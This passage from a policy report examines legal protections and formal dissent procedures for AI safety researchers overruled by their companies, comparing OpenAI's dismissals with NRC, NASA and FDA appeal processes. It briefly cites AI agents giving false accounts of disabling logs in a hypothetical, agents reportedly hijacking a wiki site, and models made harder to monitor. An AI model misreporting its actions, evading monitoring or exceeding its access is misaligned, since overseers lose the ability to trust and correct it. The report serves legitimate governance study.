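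*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The three researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

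### The letter and what followed

The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. They didn't ask for their jobs back. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, and asked it not to make its models harder to monitor while it relies on monitoring for safety. They also wanted clear written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

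Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. According to Constantin, they asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. In 11 sets of questions, they asked, among other things, what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November.

The members of Congress also described what sounds like a real case of overruled researchers. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to be done quickly so the models could ship on time. There is no indication that either employee was among the three OpenAI dismissed.

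As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a lawsuit by any of the three, a reply from OpenAI to the 29 October letter, or new published rules on contact with outside safety groups. California's subpoena and its lawsuit against OpenAI concern the company's security incidents, not the dismissals.

### What would decide a claim by the three

Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, that it cited the handling of information as its reason, or that Korbak's job included dealing with METR. Wang acknowledges opening an executive's email but says it was an accident. These facts don't establish retaliation or rule it out.

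The main legal obstacle, according to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, is that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a concern inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. METR and Redwood Research are private third parties, even though OpenAI had invited people from both to investigate. Bullock, whom Nolan quotes, was speaking before the researchers published their accounts and had no firm view on whether the dismissals were justified.

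A claim would therefore probably have to rest on something the researchers told people inside OpenAI, possibly in Balesni's discussions with executives. If he warned them that less monitorable models posed a specific danger of catastrophe, that might have been a protected report to people with authority over him. If he discussed only the terms of an industry agreement, those discussions probably weren't protected. The letter doesn't show which he did, and it contains no allegation that any of the three had reported a violation of law.

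If one of them did make a protected report, these facts would matter most:

- whether the people who decided on the dismissal knew about the report;
- what each researcher shared with outsiders, and whether a manager had approved it;
- what OpenAI's written rules were at the time;
- how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same things.

OpenAI might argue that the disappearing messages suggest the researchers were hiding something, while the researchers could answer that many people use the setting routinely. The messages may no longer exist to show what anyone shared. OpenAI might also have different evidence about each of the three researchers, so one could have a good claim while another had none.

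Employees often struggle to prove why an employer acted. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI denied any connection and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that almost nobody can prove that her dismissal was retaliation. SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove by putting a heavy burden of proof on the company, but it would cover a child-safety concern only if the company had broken SB 53 or the danger was catastrophic.

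### Federal protection at listed companies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies. It has covered Google and Meta staff for years and became relevant to Anthropic when it listed its shares in November 2026. The Act generally doesn't cover employees of private companies such as OpenAI.

Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report conduct they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, certain other kinds of fraud or a breach of the SEC's rules. They can report to a supervisor, an internal investigator, a federal agency or a member of Congress. The conduct doesn't have to pose a catastrophic danger. Suppose an Anthropic researcher finds 12 cases in which the company's agents gave false accounts of disabled logs, and then reads a statement to investors that the agents always report their actions accurately. The researcher would be protected for telling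 a manager that the statement is misleading, if it was reasonable to think that investors would care.

The burdens of proof resemble SB 53's. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an employee must show that the report contributed to the employer's action, but not that the employer meant to retaliate. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. An employee must first complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, and can go to federal court if the department hasn't made a final decision 180 days later. An employer can't use an arbitration clause signed before the dispute to keep the case out of court. An employee who wins can get reinstatement, back pay with interest and legal costs.

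The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay and direct access to a federal court, and it can protect employees of private companies too. But the employee must report to the SEC before the retaliation occurs. Paul Somers, a vice-president at Digital Realty Trust, reported suspected securities violations to senior management and lost his job before telling the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation did not cover him.

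A researcher who reports a misleading statement only to a manager therefore has no Dodd-Frank claim if the company dismisses them, but may have one if they sent the SEC a written tip before the dismissal. Neither federal law protects a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous but believes the company has told investors the truth about it.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley's bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill much of this gap because it covers poor responses to dangers even when no law is broken and the danger is less than catastrophic. It would also protect contractors and former employees, provide for reinstatement and double back pay, and prevent companies from using employment contracts to take those rights away.

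The bill has not become law. Congress was still considering federal proposals in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged it to expand them. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and supporters would have to introduce it again.

Even if it passed, the Act, like SB 53, would leave the technical question mostly unresolved. A court might have to consider whether a company's response to a danger was appropriate, which comes closer to the researcher's complaint than any existing American law does. But the researcher would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, so a court could rule for them without deciding whether another week of experiments was necessary.

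### New York's wider protection

New York protects warnings about dangers that are lawful and far less serious than a catastrophe, so a researcher there could get past the first step of a claim more easily than one in California. New York also forbids employers to retaliate by harming former employees' job prospects, which matters in an industry with only a few frontier developers.

An employee who wins a retaliation claim in New York can recover lost pay and legal fees and may get their job back. The court can add a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully, maliciously or wantonly. Suing carries some risk, because the court can order the employee to pay the employer's legal fees if the claim had no basis in law or fact.

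California is more favourable to the researcher when the dispute is about why the employer acted. In either state, an employer can defend itself by showing that it acted on other grounds, but only California requires clear and convincing evidence. If jurors thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the company would have dismissed the researcher anyway for copying files, the company might well win in New York and lose in California.

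| Law | What the report must concern | Who can receive it | Usual time limit for a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A violation of SB 53, or a danger from a catastrophic risk | The Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company | Probably three years |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Securities fraud, certain other frauds, or a breach of SEC rules | A supervisor, an internal investigator, a federal agency or a member of Congress | 180 days |
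| Dodd-Frank | A violation of securities law | The SEC | Six years |
| New York Labor Law | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Two years |

None of these laws lists journalists among the people who can receive a report.

### Non-disparagement terms and the Right to Warn

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement and threatened their equity if they refused. Such an agreement forbids criticism of the company, even when it is based on public information, whereas a confidentiality agreement only forbids revealing the company's secrets.

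Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign when he left that year. Sayidali and colleagues report that this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. After press coverage in May 2024, Altman backed away from the threat to take back equity, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). OpenAI removed the clause from its standard departure papers and released most former employees from it.

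In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* counts 11 signatories from OpenAI and two with ties to Google DeepMind. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

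1. Companies will not ban criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
2. Employees will have an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. Companies will support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
4. Companies will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

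The second principle would have given an overruled researcher something close to an outside judge, though one without the power to change the decision. The fourth principle is the most contentious, partly because "failed" is ambiguous. A process has plainly failed if nobody answers a report, but it is much less clear that it has failed if the board reads about the 12 runs, consults an expert and agrees with leadership. If the word is read broadly, anyone who lost an internal argument could publish the evidence.

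Companies have made the most progress on the first principle. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its departure agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. It added a similar promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy that October. The anonymous hotlines at OpenAI and Anthropic partly meet the second principle, but the reports go to people inside the company. No frontier developer appears to have accepted the fourth principle.

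### Why SB 53 does not protect disclosure to the press

SB 53 protects disclosures only to the recipients it lists, which do not include journalists. Its ban on contracts that prevent protected disclosures has the same limit, so a company can still enforce an ordinary confidentiality agreement against someone who sends transcripts to a newspaper. The company may also be able to sue them for revealing trade secrets, since federal whistleblower immunity covers confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers but not to reporters.

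There are sensible reasons for this. Transcripts of an unreleased model might help a competitor or show an attacker how to evade the company's monitoring, and nobody can take them back once they are public. An official can demand the rest of the records and keep them confidential, while a reporter usually has to work from what the source provides. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations either, although a group such as METR could examine the evidence far better than most newspapers.

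The case for protecting public disclosure is that official channels may do nothing, especially when the company has broken no law. Companies also don't always disclose incidents promptly. Nolan reports that OpenAI apparently knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed this only after independent researchers revealed it. European law protects some people who go public after an authority has failed to act. California could do the same, perhaps for covered employees who report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General and receive no answer within a fixed time.

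Someone who only wants to give a general warning doesn't need such a law. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon would testify to the City Council on 5 October, at the Speaker's request. A former employee can offer such an opinion without revealing the company's secrets, and the company can no longer fire them for it.

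The researcher in the invented case wants to make a more specific claim. They could resign and say publicly that their former employer releases agents without investigating signs of deception thoroughly enough. A well-drafted statement might reveal nothing confidential, but the company would deny it and outsiders could not tell who was right. Saying that the model lied about disabling a log in 12 of 2,000 runs would give journalists something to ask about, but would probably breach the researcher's confidentiality agreement. Publishing the 12 transcripts would let other experts begin to test the over-persistence explanation, though they would still lack the other 1,988 runs and access to the network. Publishing them would also give the company its strongest grounds for dismissing and suing the researcher.

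## Formal appeals for technical dissent in nuclear regulation, spaceflight and drug review

An overruled AI researcher can take a finding to an investigator, a director, an official or a reporter, but none of them has to answer the technical question in writing. Three US government agencies promise their own staff something closer to a written answer. NASA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, each have a procedure that lets employees dispute the agency's science or engineering without accusing anyone of misconduct.

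### The NRC's Differing Professional Opinion programme

A differing professional opinion is a disagreement with a position the NRC has already adopted, normally in a signed document. Employees who object to a draft use a separate non-concurrence process, and if they lose, they can file a differing opinion once the agency issues the document. The NRC sends allegations of misconduct to its inspector general, which leaves the programme to handle honest disagreement.

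NRC (2023) set out the procedure in a directive that took effect in July 2023. The agency began rolling out a faster version in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), so some of these steps and deadlines may have changed:

1. An employee or contractor files a written dissent, normally after discussing the problem with managers. It explains what the agency's position is, why it is wrong, what might happen if the agency keeps it, and what the alternatives are. The filer can also nominate panel members in order of preference.
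2. A programme manager screens the dissent within 10 business days. The manager can then spend another 10 trying "rapid resolution", which usually means a meeting between the filer and the official who will decide the case.
3. If that fails, the agency appoints a panel within 10 business days. It normally has three members, including one from the filer's list. The chair can't be the filer's immediate or second-line supervisor, and the panel should, as far as possible, exclude anyone who helped form the disputed position.
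4. The panel agrees a short summary of the issues with the filer, then examines records and interviews people. It can consult outside experts, such as scientists at a national laboratory. It has 75 business days to report, and should ignore the filer's motives and qualifications.
5. The head of the office or region that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally decides the case within 30 business days and explains the decision in writing. The panel's recommendations don't bind them.
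6. An employee who is still dissatisfied has 15 business days to appeal, usually to the Executive Director for Operations, the agency's most senior staff official. The goal for deciding an appeal is 77 business days, and there is no further appeal. Contractors can't appeal at all.

The fifth step is the weakest because the official who decides may have approved the disputed position. But the filer normally receives both the panel's report and the decision, so an office head who rejects the panel's advice has to give reasons to someone who knows that advice and can take both documents to a higher official.

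When a case closes, the NRC lists it on an internal website and keeps the file for 30 years. Filers can ask for public release, with or without their names, and managers decide what to publish. The programme doesn't accept unsigned dissents, though a manager can file on behalf of an employee who wants to stay anonymous.

### The Diablo Canyon dissent

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. New research suggested that three nearby faults could shake the plant harder than one of the earthquakes assumed in its licence. Peck argued that, under the licence, the plant should not operate until its owner had shown that safety equipment would survive the stronger shaking.

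Peck had already objected through the non-concurrence process when he filed a differing professional opinion in July 2013. The panel disagreed with him. The NRC had examined how the plant would withstand a large earthquake on another fault, the Hosgri, and the panel considered that analysis an acceptable standard for the new findings. The responsible office director rejected the dissent in May 2014. The Executive Director for Operations rejected Peck's appeal that September, about 14 months after the original filing. The NRC then published the case file.

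Peck lost at every stage, but he got a reply that addressed his argument. Anyone who knows the subject can read the file and judge whether the Hosgri analysis was the right comparison. The researcher in the hypothetical case has only leadership's brief answer that the model was over-persistent, and outsiders can't read it.

### What the published cases leave out

Published cases are a poor guide to how often NRC dissenters succeed. If a quick resolution satisfies the filer, they withdraw the dissent and the agency keeps the file internal. The public record therefore includes long defeats such as Peck's but may omit some of the programme's most successful cases.

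A right to dissent also doesn't make employees feel safe using it. *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) discusses a survey of how free the agency's staff felt to use its two formal dissent procedures. The NRC completed its own study of reprisal and its chilling effect in June 2018, and cited that study as one reason for revising its dissent programme in 2023. The inspector general can give the programme's managers figures on how many employees alleged reprisal, how many of those allegations led to investigations, and how many were substantiated. AI companies could collect and publish the same figures for their own dissent channels.

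### NASA's separate line of technical authority

NASA's procedure grew out of two fatal accidents. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger in unusually cold weather because rubber seals in the boosters might fail. NASA officials challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers reversed it, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew.

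In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke up on its return, and its seven crew died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had been expected to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. It recommended an independent technical authority with no responsibility for the programme's schedule or cost. NASA (2013) traces both its technical authorities and its protection of dissent to the board's report.

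NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine, all outside the line of managers who run a project. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* (2008) explains that authority runs from the agency's head, the Administrator, down each line separately. If an engineer and a project manager disagree, the dispute moves up both lines together, one level at a time, so a technical official and a manager hear it at each level.

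Under NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a technical authority can give a project binding directions on the authority's own requirements. A manager who objects can ask for a review at a higher level, but can't treat the direction as advice and carry on. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't issue binding directions.

Individual employees can start a dispute too. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges "is not in the best interests of NASA" and considers important enough for higher management to review promptly. In 2020, NASA updated the process and dropped its earlier name, "dissenting opinion" (NASA, 2023). Under NASA's rules for spaceflight projects, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. A higher manager then makes and records a decision, which the dissenter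 can appeal as far as the Administrator.

NASA's Administrator can still overrule dissenting officials. In June 2006, the agency's chief engineer and head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off its fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials recorded their objections but did not press them further because they agreed that the crew could shelter there. Discovery's safe return doesn't show that Griffin judged the risk correctly, but he did know who disagreed and why when he made the decision.

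### The FDA's procedure for scientific disputes

The FDA has separate centres for drugs, medical devices, vaccines and other products. Under FDA (2009), a staff guide last updated in 2021, each centre must have its own procedure for scientific disputes that could significantly affect public health. If staff can't settle a dispute among themselves, the centre's director must give a written decision. At the centre for vaccines and other biological products, the director has 30 days to decide after receiving the complete file.

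At the FDA, an employee who disagrees with their centre's director has 10 days to appeal to the agency. A review board led by the chief scientist obtains the centre's records and can interview those involved. Board members from that centre stand aside. The board should finish within 60 days of the appeal, and the commissioner should decide within 90.

This appeal is narrower than the NRC's. The board asks whether the centre followed its procedures, considered all the relevant evidence and let the employee raise concerns at every level. The centre's decision stands if it did all three; otherwise, the commissioner can send the case back. The question about evidence brings the board close to the merits, because it has to understand the science to tell whether a missing test was relevant. An AI researcher could likewise ask why nobody had checked the other 1,960 runs.

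The approval of eteplirsen in 2016 tested these limits. Eteplirsen is a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which muscles lack the protein dystrophin. In one study of 12 treated patients, dystrophin averaged 0.44 per cent of the normal amount after 48 weeks, up from 0.16 per cent. Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug centre, thought such an increase was reasonably likely to help patients, which is the legal standard for accelerated approval. Ellis Unger, a senior official whose office had reviewed the drug, thought the increase was far too small.

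Unger appealed in July 2016. Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, led the review, which went beyond procedure and criticised both the evidence for the drug and Woodcock's early involvement in the decision. Commissioner Robert Califf deferred to Woodcock's judgement in September, and the FDA approved the drug on condition that its maker, Sarepta, run a further trial.

Because Califf deferred, the appeal did not replace one official's scientific judgement with another's. But the FDA published the main documents, including Unger's objections and Borio's criticisms, so doctors and insurers could decide for themselves how much to trust the approval.

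### The five tests applied to the agencies

| Test | NRC | NASA | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee can start it | Yes, after screening | Yes | Yes, if the dispute is scientific and could significantly affect public health |
| It examines the merits | Yes | Yes | Yes within the centre, but only partly on appeal |
| The reviewer sees the evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The reviewer is independent | Partly. The panel has a member from the filer's list, but an agency manager decides | Partly. Technical officials sit outside the project, but the Administrator oversees both | Partly. Board members from the centre stand aside, but the commissioner decides |
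| It can change the decision | Yes, through the office head or an appeal | Yes, at each higher level | Yes within the centre. On appeal, the commissioner can return the case |

None of the three appeal processes has an outside judge, since someone who runs the agency makes the final decision. But their reviewers can get evidence more easily than reviewers in almost any route open to an AI researcher, because they work for the organisation that holds the records and don't have to negotiate for access.

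### What an AI company could copy

NASA is the closest comparison because, like an AI company, it has to decide whether its own product is ready while its schedule slips. Disputes at the NRC and the FDA are mostly about other organizations' reactors and drugs. An AI company could give a senior safety researcher a separate budget and a direct line to the board, and make that person's objection binding unless the chief executive overrules it in writing.

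A company could also adopt most of the NRC's panel rules without a change in the law. It could let the researcher choose one panel member, require the panel to agree on the question with the researcher before starting, and give the researcher working time to write the dissent. In the invented case, agreeing on the question would matter a great deal, because the panel could easily answer "Did leadership consider the report?" but would need someone to run experiments to answer "Does over-persistence explain the 12 false accounts?"

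Other features depend on public authority. NRC files are government records, so anyone can request them under the Freedom of Information Act, though the agency may withhold parts of them. Congress can also ask for them, as Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur did in September, when they asked the NRC to provide within 15 days every formal dissent about its current regulatory overhaul, along with management's responses (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). An AI company could promise to publish its dissents, but it could also abandon that promise when one became embarrassing.

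Financial conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. NRC employees generally can't own shares in the companies they regulate, but panel members at an AI company would probably own shares in the company whose release they were reviewing. A company could bring in an outside member without shares, perhaps from the METR team that already works inside Anthropic. A public regulator isn't necessarily independent either, since the NRC is shortening its dissent procedure under pressure from Congress and the White House to license reactors faster.

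### Proposals for AI companies

The Right to Warn letter calls for an independent recipient for concerns, and AIWI and the Future of Life Institute look for a right of appeal. These measures cover parts of such a procedure. AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued in 2023 that developers need internal auditors who report to the board and can also receive whistleblowers' concerns.

These proposals would get a finding to someone new, but they don't specify who would do the technical work or what the researcher would receive at the end. An appeal to a board committee could still produce a letter confirming only that the right people had made the decision. Adding a panel like the NRC's would fill this gap by requiring three qualified people, one of them chosen by the researcher, to state in writing whether they thought the finding was right.

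**Delay** is the most serious objection. Under the NRC's 2023 timetable, a researcher who filed on 11 March would get a decision in September, and an appeal could last into January. The 10-business-day screening alone would end on 25 March, a day after the planned release.

Former NRC officials have also complained about how long the process takes. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) summarises a workshop whose participants wanted faster decisions, more ways to settle disputes without escalation, and effort proportionate to the issue's safety significance. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which held the workshop, wants reactors licensed faster, so it had a reason to emphasise delay. But the participants also defended the programme as critical to the agency's safety culture, and their suggestions would suit an AI company well. A panel could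 take a week to answer the narrow question about 12 runs, and leave a dispute about the whole model for a longer review.

The appeal also needn't stop all other work. At the FDA, a disputed decision goes ahead unless the centre's director finds that the appeal raises substantial questions about a significant public health risk and that delay would not itself harm the public. An AI company could adopt a similar rule but give the choice to a board committee, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, because a centre director at the FDA may be ruling on a challenge to their own decision.

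Leaks are a risk because a panel creates a clear written account of what might be wrong with an unreleased model. The Associated Press obtained Peck's dissent and reported on it in August 2014, while his appeal was pending. The NRC restricts open cases to people who need access, and a company could do the same. Refusing to hear dissents might not prevent leaks, since researchers have more reason to go to a newspaper when they lack a fair chance of an answer inside the company.

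Frivolous filings are easier to control. The NRC rejects repeat dissents unless they contain significant new information, and it requires filers to explain the consequences of leaving the agency's position unchanged. If an AI company received 50 dissents a year and each took three panel members two days, the reviews would take 300 working days, or a little more than one full-time employee's year. Complex cases would take far longer, but the company could reserve full panels for findings that would matter if they were true.

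The shortage of qualified panel members may be harder to solve, because many of the people at the company who could judge a misalignment finding will have helped build the model or approve its release. The NRC faces a milder version of this problem, so its rule against using people who formed the disputed position applies only "to the extent possible".

A company could borrow people from other research teams or bring in an outside evaluator, as the NRC does with national laboratories. The evaluator would need access to the transcripts and probably to the model, so the company would have to arrange contracts and security clearance before any dispute arose. If it waited until 11 March to look for an evaluator, the model would probably be on sale before the evaluator could start reading the transcripts.
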